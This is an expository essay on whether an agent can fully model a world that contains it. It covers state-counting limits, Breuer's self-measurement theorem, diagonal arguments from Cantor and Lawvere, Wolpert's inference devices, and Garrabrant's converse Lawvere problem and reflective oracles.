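Lloyd's estimate for the universe limits this strategy, since it applies even if someone turned all the matter within the horizon into a single computer. The universe may be infinite, however, and an agent might keep collecting notebooks forever. Its memory would then have no fixed maximum, but it would still be finite at every moment, so the counting proof would always apply to its current number of states. An infinite universe would also contain infinitely many things to represent.

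A system may be unable to grow without limit. *Introduction to Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2024) describes de Sitter space, a model of a universe whose expansion is accelerating. Physicists believe the model's later stages approximate our universe. Every observer in de Sitter space is surrounded by a horizon at a fixed distance, and can both see and influence only what is inside it. If our universe continues to behave like this model, an observer will never be able to use matter beyond the horizon as memory. By the holographic principle, the region inside the horizon can hold only a finite amount of information, however large the whole universe is.

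### Running out of time

Checking a large number of possibilities can also take more time than is available, as the philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Suppose a computer checks whether a set of beliefs is consistent by writing out a truth table, which has one line for every combination of true and false. For 138 logically independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even if the computer checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, as Cherniak supposed, the full table would take roughly 60 billion years, over four times the age of the universe.

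This computer needs little memory because it can check the lines one at a time and reuse the same space. It needs only 138 bits to keep track of the current line. It is too slow, but a faster machine could finish the check. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, so even at a thousand operations per line it would finish in less than a microsecond. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that the true limit for a machine working in parallel is about a thousand times lower, but such a machine would still finish within a second. A cleverer method than a truth table can also save time.

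Lloyd estimates that the matter in the observable universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. That is easily enough to go through all 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of 300 yes/no facts once, but the universe does not have enough memory to store a separate yes/no result for each combination.

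## When the agent is part of what it models

So far, the list of possibilities could leave the agent out. The thermostat had to represent the condition of a room, but not its own. When an agent models the whole world it is part of, each complete possibility must also include the agent's own state.

Suppose an agent has A states and the rest of the world has E states. If every combination can occur, the whole world has A × E states. That is more than A whenever E is at least 2, so the agent cannot have a different state for each state of the world. Adding memory to the agent doesn't change this, because its memory is part of the world. For example, a thermostat with two states in a room with three possible conditions gives a world with six states. If the thermostat has four states instead, the world has twelve, and each thermostat state still occurs in three of them.

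If each state of the agent stands for one state of the whole world, the agent is completely right when its present state stands for the world's actual state. The agent has only A states, so it can be completely right in at most A of the world's A × E states, or 1/E of them. For the two-state thermostat, that is at most two states out of six.

### A world of four bits

Suppose a world consists of four bits. Two make up the agent and the other two are its surroundings. We write 01|10 for the state in which the agent's bits are 01 and the surrounding bits are 10. The world has 4 × 4 = 16 possible states.

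The agent treats its own bits as a copy of its surroundings, so its state 01 represents the world state 01|01. It is right about the whole world, including itself, in four world states: 00|00, 01|01, 10|10 and 11|11. The self-knowledge takes no extra memory, because the two bits that record the surroundings are also the agent's own state. In 01|10, the agent is right about itself but wrong about its surroundings.

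A different rule, such as treating its bits as the reverse of the outside bits, would make the agent right in four other states. No rule could make it right in five, because two of the five would contain the same agent state, which can stand for only one of them.

If all 16 states were equally likely, the agent would be completely right a quarter of the time by chance. Observation improves on this by changing which states occur. Right after the agent copies the outside bits into its memory, the world must be in one of the four matching states, so the agent is always right. It stays right until something changes. If an outside bit then flips unnoticed, the world might go from 01|01 to 01|11, and the agent would be wrong because its own state had not changed.

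Both cases follow from a general formula. If P(a, e) is the probability that the agent is in state a and its surroundings are in state e, the probability that the agent is completely right is at most

Σₐ maxₑ P(a, e)

For each agent state, we find the most likely state of the surroundings and take the probability that the two occur together. We then add these probabilities. If all 16 combined states are equally likely, the sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. After copying, if the four matching states are equally likely, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

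Now suppose the agent has only one of the four bits, and its surroundings have three. The world still has 2 × 8 = 16 states, but the agent can be completely right in at most two of them. The two-bit agent had a different state for each state of its surroundings, but the one-bit agent has only two states for eight, so it cannot encode everything outside it, let alone itself as well. If it copies the first outside bit, it knows nothing about the other two, and four states of the surroundings remain possible.

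An agent can have a different state for each state of its surroundings only if it has at least as many possible states as they do. It must therefore have at least half of the world's total capacity in bits. A brain is much too small, because even the Bekenstein bound on the information it could hold is a tiny fraction of Lloyd's estimate for the matter in the observable universe. In the unbounded environments that Lewandowski and colleagues describe, no finite agent has half of the world's capacity.

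### Fitting inside one's own head

Demski and Garrabrant write that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." They argue that because an agent is part of its environment, an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent. This self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

The argument is correct if the self-model is a separate component that must work whatever state the agent is in. Suppose a robot has 100 bits of memory and reserves 60 of them for a model of its memory. The model has 2⁶⁰ states and the memory has 2¹⁰⁰, so many memory states must share a model state. Even if the robot reserved 99 bits, at least two memory states would share a model state. The model could have a different state for each memory state only if it used all 100 bits, and it would then be the memory itself.

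But a smaller self-model can be exact in some states. If the robot reads its model on the assumption that the other 40 bits are all zeros, the 60 bits correctly determine all 100 whenever that assumption holds, which is in 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ memory states. The two-bit agent in the four-bit world is another exception, because it doesn't need a separate self-model. An agent smaller than its world can therefore have an exact and complete model of it in some cases, but not in every case.

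People often explain the claim with a map that lies in the room it depicts. A complete map must show itself, the map on that map, and so on. If the first map is a metre wide and each later map is a tenth as wide as the one before, the eleventh is 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. That is about the size of an atom, so there is nothing smaller to draw it with.

One objection to this argument is that some fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part of the world might likewise contain all the detail of the whole. For example, a world could be an infinite row of cells, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each containing a 0 or a 1. The agent consists of the even-numbered cells, and cell 2n always has the same content as cell n. Reading the agent's cells in order (2, 4, 6, ...) then gives the contents of cells 1, 2, 3, ..., which is the entire row, including the agent.

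The construction works only if the row is infinite. There are as many even numbers as there are whole numbers, because each number n can be paired with 2n. In a finite set, a part always has fewer elements than the whole. If the row had only eight cells, cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 would copy cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the agent would have no record of cells 5 and 7. Physical agents have a finite number of states, so the fractal objection does not apply to them.

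An infinite agent has room for a copy of everything, but its knowledge is complete only if the copy is correct. Suppose cell 5 changes and all the even-numbered cells stay as they are. The agent's state hasn't changed, but its copy of cell 5, in cell 10, is now wrong.

### Programs that contain their own source code

The regress of maps within maps suggests that a complete self-description is impossible even in principle. Computer programs show otherwise. A *quine*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that produces its own source code without reading it from outside. This instruction in English works in the same way:

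Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints exactly the text above. There is no regress because the text contains a copy of its first half and a rule for producing the whole from that half, rather than a complete copy of itself.

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now known as the *recursion theorem*. For any procedure t that a computer can carry out on a program's text and a further input y, there is a program e that, given only y, produces t(e, y), so e does what t would do if t were given e's text along with y.

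To prove this, for any program x, let d(x) be the program "given y, run x on the pair (x, y)". A computer can write out d(x) from the text of x. Let p be the program that takes a pair (x, y) and computes t(d(x), y). The program we want is e = d(p). Given y, it runs p on the pair (p, y), which computes t(d(p), y). This equals t(e, y) because e = d(p).

A program can therefore measure its own length, search its own text for errors or simulate itself. Demski and Garrabrant also use quining in one of their decision problems, where an agent and its universe are short programs that refer to each other's source code. So their claim about heads doesn't mean that a program can't have its own text.

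However, a program's text stays the same while its memory changes. Suppose a program stores one bit from a sensor every second. After a day it has received 86,400 bits, so its memory could have any of 2⁸⁶⁴⁰⁰ contents. The program can work out from its text how it would respond to each, but not which one it has, because the text is the same in every case. Similarly, to explain why a neural network misclassified a particular picture, an engineer would need the numbers the network learned during training as well as the code that trained it.

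A program can look up any bit in its memory, but it can't keep a complete copy of an arbitrary memory inside that memory. It could save a copy to a disc, but the disc would then be part of the system, and the copy would be out of date as soon as the memory changed. The problem is smaller for a program that starts from a known state and receives no input, because its code then determines all its later states. If such a program ends by erasing its memory, it can represent its final state in advance using very little storage.

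An agent can also include itself in its model as a shorter program that behaves identically. For example, if an agent deliberates for a million steps and then always turns left, its model of the world can replace it with the program "turn left". The model then predicts everything the agent does but omits what happens in the agent's memory during the deliberation.

### Worlds with short descriptions

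The agent's model can also include its present memory. One method treats the world as a file with a hole where the agent's memory sits. It compresses everything outside the hole and stores the result in the hole. Decompressing the memory recovers everything outside, and filling the hole with the memory itself completes the state of the world, so the memory never has to contain a description of itself.

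Suppose, for example, that a world has 16 bits and the agent has four of them. The other 12 bits are three copies of a four-bit pattern, and the agent stores a fourth copy. If the pattern is 0110, the state of the whole world is 0110 0110 0110 0110. The agent knows this entire state even though it has only a quarter of the world's bits.

This works for 16 of the world's 65,536 states, which is the maximum for an agent with 16 states. In nearly all the others, the outside bits don't repeat, and the method fails for the same reason that no compression program can shorten every file. But if the 16 regular states occur 99% of the time, the agent has complete knowledge 99% of the time.

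The agent must also store the part of itself that does the decompressing. If this part occupies further bits, they count as part of the world outside the hole, so the compressed description has to cover them too. This is easy if the bits never change, but if they change as the agent thinks, the description must change with them.

The world has many regularities, but it isn't obvious that they are enough for an agent to fit a complete model of the world in its memory. The air in a room contains about 10²⁷ molecules. A brain that stored one bit per atom could hold only about 10²⁶ bits, and no known method could compress the positions of all the molecules to that size. An agent might instead store a short set of laws and initial conditions that determines where they all are.

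### Storing equations instead of states

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, takes this approach in *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*. He argues that it isn't difficult to write down a model of a world that contains the model. He starts with the *lazy data structure*, which programmers use to represent infinite lists in finite space. For example, a program can represent the list of all even numbers by the rule "the n-th entry is 2n" and calculate an entry only when someone asks for it.

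Wentworth applies the idea to a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. In his version, the machine also receives input bits and random bits and sends output bits at every step. A few equations describe everything that happens. The next content of a tape cell depends on its present content and, if the head is at that cell, on the head's state. The head's next state depends on its present state, the cell it is reading and the bits that arrive, and the output depends on the head's state.

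These equations apply to every cell at every step, so they describe infinitely many quantities in a small space. The programmer can write them on the tape before the machine starts. The equations must also describe the tape's initial contents, which include the equations themselves, and quining makes this possible. The machine can then use ordinary probability theory to answer questions about itself, such as how likely cell 500 is to contain a 1 at step 2,000.

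The difficulty now is answering the questions. Wentworth's machine sends output at every step, so it may have to decide before it finishes calculating. If it simulates its own history step by step, and each simulated step takes 100 real ones, after a million steps the simulation has only reached step 10,000. Some questions may have a shortcut, but the equations don't guarantee one.

Other questions have no answer. Suppose the machine sends 00 while it is calculating, then 10 to answer "zero" or 11 to answer "one". The programmer asks it to work out which answer it is less likely to give first, and to give that one. The calculation might never finish, in which case there is no first answer, and even an outside observer with unlimited computing power could not find one. Wentworth blames the question rather than the model. He also points out that the machine can behave consistently by choosing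 at random, so that each answer has a probability of 1/2. He concludes that the central problem of self-embedded models is to find methods that can answer more questions.

This holds for a machine with an unlimited tape. Wentworth suggests that the machine could store the data it receives and look them up if they become relevant. A finite agent can store the laws of a world that contains it, because the equations take up little space, but it will eventually run out of room for the data. Two different histories must then leave it in the same state. Wentworth mentions the obvious remedy, which is to discard information that the agent is unlikely to need for future questions.

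If an agent only needs to predict its own actions and observations, a very small model may be enough. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines the smallest exact model that does this, called the *canonical joint model*. This model puts two histories in the same state if they lead to the same predictions about future actions and observations. Suppose a thermostat's readings alternate between cold and warm, and it heats after each cold reading. Two states are enough for the joint model, however complicated the room is. But the model covers only what happens under the agent's actual policy, so it can't predict what the readings would be if the heater stayed off.

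The same idea could be applied to AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment from outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the most direct way to embed it as using a single probability distribution for both its observations and its own actions. According to the paper, researchers usually assume without proof that this fails. One known obstacle, unrelated to storage, is that AIXI isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the environments it considers, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out.

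### Breuer's theorem

Each of these constructions gives an agent complete knowledge in some possible states of its world, but not all. Even an agent far smaller than its world can have this partial success. The claim that "an agent can't fit inside its own head" therefore holds only in the sense that an agent can't have complete knowledge in every possible state of its world.

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a result of this kind without counting states. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), he showed that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) sets out the two maps used in the argument.

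1. Each state of the whole system determines a state of the observer. The *restriction map* takes the first to the second. In the four-bit world, it takes 01|10 to 01.
2. The result of any measurement the observer has made is part of the observer's state. If the observer uses a notebook, the notebook counts as part of the observer.
3. To draw a conclusion about the whole, the observer has to go back from its own state to the states of the whole that are compatible with it. This is the *inference map*. It may make use of the laws of physics and the design of the measuring device, but its only input is the observer's present state.
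4. Suppose two states of the whole have the same restriction. The observer is then in the same state in both cases, so the inference map gives the same result, and the observer cannot tell them apart.
5. If the surroundings can differ while the observer's state stays the same, two such states exist. The observer therefore cannot distinguish all states of the whole.

In the four-bit world, the inference map takes 01 back to four states: 01|00, 01|01, 01|10 and 01|11. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) calls this map ambiguous. If the agent has just copied its surroundings, it can use that fact to exclude three of the four states, and it then knows the state of the whole world. The theorem allows this, but it forbids a method of measurement that would also have identified the other three states if any of them had been the actual state.

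Breuer's result holds for both deterministic and random processes, because the argument compares states at a single moment, regardless of how they arose or what happens next. The size of the observer's memory doesn't matter either. Suppose an agent has a million states and a light switch beside it has two. If the switch can change position without any change in the agent, the agent can't tell those two states of the whole system apart. The pigeonhole principle gives the same answer for finite systems, but Breuer's argument also applies to the infinite row of cells.

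The theorem also covers quantum systems. Two spins can be in any of four entangled states, known as Bell states, that someone with access to both spins can tell apart perfectly. But in all four states, each spin on its own is equally likely to be up or down along any axis. An observer consisting of only one spin would therefore be in the same state in all four cases. Breuer derives the general conclusion that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. A second observer, outside both, might be able to measure them.

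Breuer's follow-up paper, *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), applies this to measurement. After a measuring device interacts with a quantum system, the two together may be in a superposition of several outcomes, or one outcome may have occurred without our knowing which. Only the superposition has *interference terms*, which someone could in principle detect by an experiment on the device and the system together. The paper concludes that the device itself cannot determine whether these terms are present, so it may systematically mistake a superposition for a definite outcome. The paper connects this with Wigner's friend, a problem in which a physicist makes a measurement inside a sealed laboratory while a colleague outside describes the whole laboratory as a superposition.

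The quantum version needs an assumption that the classical one doesn't. In the four-bit world, the restriction of 01|10 is obviously 01, but for an entangled system we have to choose which state to assign to the observer's part. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* notes that Breuer used the *reduced state*, the standard description of one part of a quantum system on its own. According to *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, Breuer's results don't imply this choice and leave considerable freedom in how to define the inference. The claim that an observer can't distinguish every state from inside is therefore more secure than any particular account of what an observer in a superposition would experience.

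### What a physical observer can learn

Breuer's theorem limits what observers can know about a whole that includes them, but it doesn't determine how much they can learn about something outside themselves. That depends partly on what they know at the start. Suppose the four-bit world is reversible, meaning that different states always have different successors. If all 16 states are possible before the agent interacts with its surroundings, all 16 are possible afterwards. Each state of the agent can still occur with any state of the surroundings, so the agent can't infer anything about the surroundings' present state from its memory.

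The agent does better if its memory is certain to start as 00, because only four initial states are then possible. For example, the reversible rule "flip each memory bit if the corresponding outside bit is 1" takes them to the four matching states, 00|00, 01|01, 10|10 and 11|11, so the agent has a correct copy. If the memory had started as 11, the same rule would have produced the opposite of the outside bits. Copying in a reversible world therefore requires a memory with known contents, such as a blank one.

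In *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) studied observers of this kind in a simple classical theory of particles with positions and momenta. They found that an observer cannot learn the complete state of another system, even though the theory is deterministic. It might learn a particle's position or its momentum, but not both. This limit resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics.

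In the follow-up, *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) asked which assumptions this limit depends on. They varied how much of the observer's own state serves as its record, and how much information is available about the initial state of the measuring equipment. A "half" record might be the positions of the observer's particles without their momenta. They also distinguished between learning about the object's state before the interaction, learning about its state afterwards, and making a repeatable measurement, which gives the same result if repeated immediately.

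| Observer's record | Initial information about equipment | State before | State after | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its state | None | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half of its state | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half of its state | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Its whole state | None | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its whole state | Half | Everything | Everything | Half |
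| Its whole state | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" in the last three columns means at most half of the object's variables, such as a position or a momentum for each particle.

An observer that starts with no information about an object can still learn about the object's past by swapping states with it. In the four-bit world, a swap takes 01|10 to 10|01. The agent's memory now holds the exact values the outside bits had before the swap. But the outside bits now hold the memory's old contents, and the agent has no record of those, so it knows nothing about the current state of its surroundings.

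The fifth row is the most surprising because the limit remains even though the observer's record includes its entire state. One kind of interaction reveals everything about the object's earlier state but erases that state. Another reveals everything about the object's later state but disturbs the object in a way that also affects the record. A repeatable measurement must avoid both effects, and it reveals at most half of the information about the object's state. Gonda and colleagues conclude that the observer's incomplete knowledge of itself was not the only source of the limit found in 2024. Some initial information must still be missing for the limit to arise, because the limit vanishes in both rows where that information is complete.

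"Everything" in the table means that for each object, some sufficiently large observer can learn its state, not that a single observer can learn the state of every object. For example, suppose an observer consists of two particles moving along a line, with their two positions as its record. It can record the position and momentum of one outside particle, which are two numbers. It cannot record the positions and momenta of two outside particles, or of its own two, because either would require four numbers.

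The table also leaves out any memory needed for background knowledge. An observer's record is informative only to someone who knows what the interaction does and how the equipment was prepared. Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer knows this and do not require its record to contain it. For a thermostat, the equivalent knowledge is built into the wiring. An agent that had to store it explicitly would have less memory left for the object.

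## Limits that remain with unlimited memory

Three agents, Ada, Ben and Cleo, share food or keep it whenever they meet one another. Each may also meet an exact copy of itself, so a policy must specify an action towards each of the three. There are 2³ = 8 such policies. Three agents can carry out at most three of them, so at least five go unused. The agents might behave as follows.

| Agent | Towards Ada | Towards Ben | Towards Cleo |
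|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | share | keep | share |
| Ben | share | share | keep |
| Cleo | keep | keep | keep |

We can find a missing policy without going through all eight by reversing how each agent treats itself. The diagonal of the table shows that Ada and Ben each share with themselves, while Cleo keeps food from herself. The reversed policy is therefore to keep food from Ada and Ben and share with Cleo. Ada doesn't follow it because she shares with Ada, Ben doesn't because he shares with Ben, and Cleo doesn't because she keeps food from Cleo.

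A fourth agent, Dan, could follow this policy towards Ada, Ben and Cleo. But he also needs an action towards himself, and that action can't be its own opposite. With four agents there are 16 possible policies, and reversing the new diagonal gives one that none of the four agents follows.

This is a *diagonal argument*, which identifies one missing policy and works even for infinitely many agents. Counting gives a minimum number of missing policies, but only for a finite number of agents.

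### Cantor's and Lawvere's theorems

Georg Cantor published the infinite version in 1891. Number the agents 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Let e(n)(k) be agent n's action towards agent k, with 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping. The policy d(k) = 1 − e(k)(k) differs from agent n's policy in the action towards agent n, whatever n is, so no infinite list of agents includes every policy. The argument also works for sets too large to list. *Cantor's theorem* is that no set, however large, has as many members as it has subsets. (A policy corresponds to the subset of agents with whom one shares.)

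An infinite agent can hold a copy of the whole world that contains it, as in the earlier example of the infinite row of cells. But by Cantor's theorem, it cannot hold a list that includes every policy towards the entries on that list.

In 1969 William Lawvere found a common form for many diagonal arguments. Let A be a set of agents, B a set of actions, and f any rule that turns each action into an action, such as the reversal. A *fixed point* of f is an action that f leaves unchanged. For sets, Lawvere's theorem is that if every policy from A to B belongs to some agent in A, then every such f has a fixed point. The proof is short:

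1. Write e(a)(b) for agent a's action towards agent b.
2. Define a policy g by g(a) = f(e(a)(a)).
3. By assumption some agent p follows g, so e(p)(a) = g(a) for every a.
4. Setting a = p gives e(p)(p) = f(e(p)(p)), so e(p)(p) is a fixed point of f.

The reversal has no fixed point, so with two actions some policy must be missing. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge add that for plain sets, B can have only one member. With two or more actions, there is always a rule that replaces each action with a different one.

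nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, lists Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting theorem as further instances. The halting theorem is that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

Programs that never stop also explain why a list of all programs is possible. Suppose we number every program and write one called F, which takes a number n, runs program n on input n and outputs the opposite of the result. F is on the list, so it has a number. Given that number, F starts running itself on the same input, which starts another run, and so on forever. It never outputs anything, so no contradiction arises. Reversing "no output" still gives "no output", so "no output" is the fixed point that Lawvere's theorem requires.

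A list of agents can also come very close to a policy that it lacks. If actions are compass directions, one missing policy is to face each agent a quarter turn away from the direction that agent faces itself. But an nLab example implies that some infinite list contains, for any policy and any finite group of agents, an agent that matches the policy towards that group as closely as we like. The diagonal argument rules out only an exact match towards every agent.

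### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Suppose a forecaster with unlimited memory must display at eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon. A sensor reads the display, and the wiring turns the lamp off if the forecast is "on" and on if it is "off". Every forecast on the display is therefore wrong, however much memory the forecaster has, even though the lamp needs only one bit.

The forecaster may still know exactly what will happen. It could display "on" while writing "the lamp will be off" on a piece of paper that the sensor can't see, and the written forecast would be correct. The limit applies only to forecasts that reach the system they are about.

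Even then, many systems allow a correct forecast. Suppose a traffic service announces that a fraction x of drivers will take the bridge, and some drivers avoid it as a result, so the actual fraction is 0.8 − 0.6x. If the service announces 80%, only 32% will take the bridge, but if it announces 50%, the forecast will be correct because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The service has to find a fixed point of the drivers' response, whereas the lamp's wiring ensures that its response has no fixed point.

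Philosophers have used self-defeating predictions to argue about determinism. Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a calculating machine governed by classical physics could not predict all of its own future states. One of his reasons was that giving the machine information about its present state changes that state, which makes the information out of date.

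In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), Donald MacKay considered a person whose brain is fully deterministic. An observer who says nothing to her might predict her choice perfectly. But if she came to believe the prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state the observer had based it on. The observer might allow for this and find a prediction that would come true if she believed it, but she would not be wrong to reject it, because its accuracy depends on her believing it. MacKay concluded that no prediction of her choice has an unconditional claim to her belief. This doesn't show that the choice is undetermined, since a prediction she isn't told may still be correct.

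### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls earlier work with similar conclusions "quite informal" and starts from a precise definition. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U, the set of possible histories of the universe. The setup function X specifies how the device is set up in each history, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history.

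The device *infers* a quantity Γ, such as tomorrow's weather, if it has a setup for each possible value γ such that, in every history with that setup, it answers yes exactly when Γ has the value γ. For instance, a forecaster who can consider either "Will it rain?" or "Will it be dry?" infers the weather if she answers each question correctly in every history in which she considers it. Wolpert shows that devices for observing, remembering and controlling things have the same structure.

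His first theorem is that every device fails to infer some quantity. The proof takes the device's own answer, Y, as the quantity. To infer Y, the device would have to give a correct yes or no to "Is your answer to this question no?" That requires a setup for the value −1 in which its answer is yes exactly when its answer is no, and no history can satisfy that condition.

Wolpert applies this to Pierre-Simon Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows every force and position in nature and can calculate the whole future. Even in a deterministic universe, no such intellect inside the universe could infer everything about it. Adding a second intellect to infer what the first cannot would not help, because the two together form another device to which the theorem also applies.

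Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices, which he calls Alice and Bob, cannot both infer each other's answers if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she has a setup ("Is Bob's answer yes?") in which her answer always equals his. If Bob can infer hers, he has a setup ("Is Alice's answer no?") in which his answer is always the opposite of hers. Both setups occur together in some history, where the two answers would have to be both equal and opposite.

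The theorems hold under any laws of physics and for devices of any size and computing power. The first theorem applies even if the device answers after the event it is asked about. But Wolpert assumes that the device must answer yes or no and must be right in every history. His definition therefore excludes a device that can stay silent, as the program F does, and a forecaster who aims to be right only 99% of the time.

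Under this definition, a correct answer also counts even if the device was considering some other question and was right by accident. This strengthens the impossibility theorems, which rule out even such weak inference, but it weakens the positive results, such as Wolpert's proof that for any quantity with three or more values (when U is countable) some device infers it. His first proof shows only that a device cannot infer its own answer, so it does not imply that any device must fail to infer the weather.

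### An agent for every continuous policy

The reversal works when an agent must either share or keep. If an agent can instead share with any probability p from 0 to 1, the reversal turns p into 1 − p. This leaves 1/2 unchanged, so an agent that shares with itself with probability 1/2 may follow the reversed diagonal.

Some other rules would still have no fixed point, such as "share for certain if p is below 1/2, and otherwise never share". This rule jumps at 1/2, so a tiny change in p can change the action completely. If we allow only continuous rules, in which small changes have small effects, a fixed point always exists. The graph of a continuous function from [0,1] to itself starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. This is the one-dimensional case of *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem*.

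In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017), Scott Garrabrant asked whether a space X of agents could contain an agent for every continuous policy towards the agents in X. He also required that a small change in an agent make only a small change in its policy. Mathematically, he was looking for a topological space X and a continuous function from X onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. He called this the *converse Lawvere problem*.

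No finite set of agents can include one for every continuous policy, because "share with everyone with probability p" is a different continuous policy for each p, which makes infinitely many. Replacing the probabilities with compass directions doesn't help. A quarter turn is a continuous map with no fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem rules out having an agent for every continuous policy in that case too.

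Such a space could be used to define a *FairBot*, which cooperates with any agent as often as that agent cooperates with it. An *UnfairBot*'s probability of cooperating is one minus the other agent's. If each could only cooperate or not, no pair of actions would fit both definitions, because FairBot would have to copy UnfairBot while UnfairBot did the opposite of FairBot. If they can act with probabilities, both cooperate half the time.

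Having an agent for every continuous policy isn't obviously enough to guarantee a FairBot. For any agent A, there is then an agent that treats everyone as they treat A, but that agent may not be A itself. Garrabrant therefore posed a stronger problem. He asked for a space in which, whenever we assign every agent a continuous policy and give similar agents similar policies, at least one agent already follows the policy assigned to it.

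The failure of the usual diagonal argument does not show that either kind of space exists. Trimble's *Cantor's theorem for posets* discusses a similar problem for ordered sets, where a solution is impossible even though neither Lawvere's theorem nor counting gives a contradiction. For example, suppose there are infinitely many numbered agents, and a policy says whether to share with each one. The policy must be at least as generous to higher-numbered agents as to lower-numbered ones. The permitted policies are then to share with nobody, or with everyone from some number k upwards, so there are as many policies as agents. Swapping the two actions does not preserve their order, and every rule for changing actions that does preserve it has a fixed point.

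A further requirement is that higher-numbered agents are at least as generous as lower-numbered ones, which corresponds to Garrabrant's requirement that policies vary continuously with agents. Some agent, number n, must be the first to share with everyone. All later agents must then do the same, so the agents follow at most n + 1 different policies and leave out infinitely many others.

### A claimed disproof

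X cannot be a line, a plane, a sphere or any other *manifold*, nor a union of countably many manifolds.

The counting limit also applies to how much of an agent's description is needed to determine its policy. Suppose an infinite string of binary digits describes each agent, and consider policies that choose between two actions using only the first ten digits of the other agent's description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such policies, so some agents with different policies must have the same first 1,023 digits.

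For any X, it is impossible to match agents to policies with exactly one agent for each policy and continuity in both directions. If such a match existed, Lawvere's proof would select a fixed point for every continuous function from [0,1] to itself, and the selection would vary continuously with the function. But the function that adds a small amount ε to each number and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 has 1 as its only fixed point when ε is positive and 0 when ε is negative, so the fixed point has to jump as ε passes through zero. Garrabrant's problem avoids this because several agents may share a policy.

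Another approach would start from a *reflexive* space, which can represent the continuous functions from itself to itself. A reflexive space that contained a suitable copy of [0,1] would solve the problem. Michael Rice proved that reflexive spaces that meet a standard regularity condition cannot contain any non-trivial continuous image of that interval, so this approach cannot work for those spaces.

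Rupert McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims that the answer is no for every space X for which [0,1]^X has a suitable topology (the *exponential topology*, which some spaces lack). He argues that Lawvere's proof is constructive, so a positive answer would give a constructive way to find fixed points. He then describes a limited model of arithmetic in which, he says, some continuous function from [0,1] to itself has no fixed point.

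That step looks doubtful, because the model contains everything that a program can compute from its members, and a fixed point in one dimension is always computable from the function. If some fraction is a fixed point, a program can output it. If none is, a program can repeatedly halve the interval, checking whether f(q) is above or below q at each midpoint q and keeping the half in which the graph crosses the line y = x. Computable functions with no computable fixed point exist only in two or more dimensions.

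McCallum also claims a positive result for a modified problem that uses one notion of closeness for agents when they act and another for agents when others observe them. Each agent is a binary string of uncountable length, and he concedes that the space may be too big for practical use. The theorem covers a class of action spaces that includes the interval and the disc. Spaces in the class must be able to shrink continuously to a point, which excludes the circle. McCallum writes that the proof makes no essential use of this condition. If so, the proof would also show that every continuous function from the circle to itself has a fixed point. A quarter turn has none, so the proof must either use the condition or contain a mistake.

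*A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes the conditions of McCallum's work but does not reproduce the topological proofs, so it is not an independent check of them. Garrabrant's original question is best regarded as open.

### Reflective oracles and a different logic

A version of the question that replaces continuity with computability does have a positive answer. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. (The rule is slightly looser for programs that might never stop.)

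Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But the oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes the probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. The oracle can therefore answer consistently even though the program's output switches abruptly with the answer.

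With a reflective oracle, there is a single numbered list of agents that includes every policy towards the list that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The main obstacle is that some programs never stop, so they have no complete policy. A general procedure turns each program into one that always stops:

1. Ask the oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
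2. Toss a coin. On heads, stop and output 1 if the answer was yes or 0 if it was no.
3. On tails, ask the same question about 3/4 (after a yes) or 1/4 (after a no), and toss again. Continue to halve the remaining range in this way.

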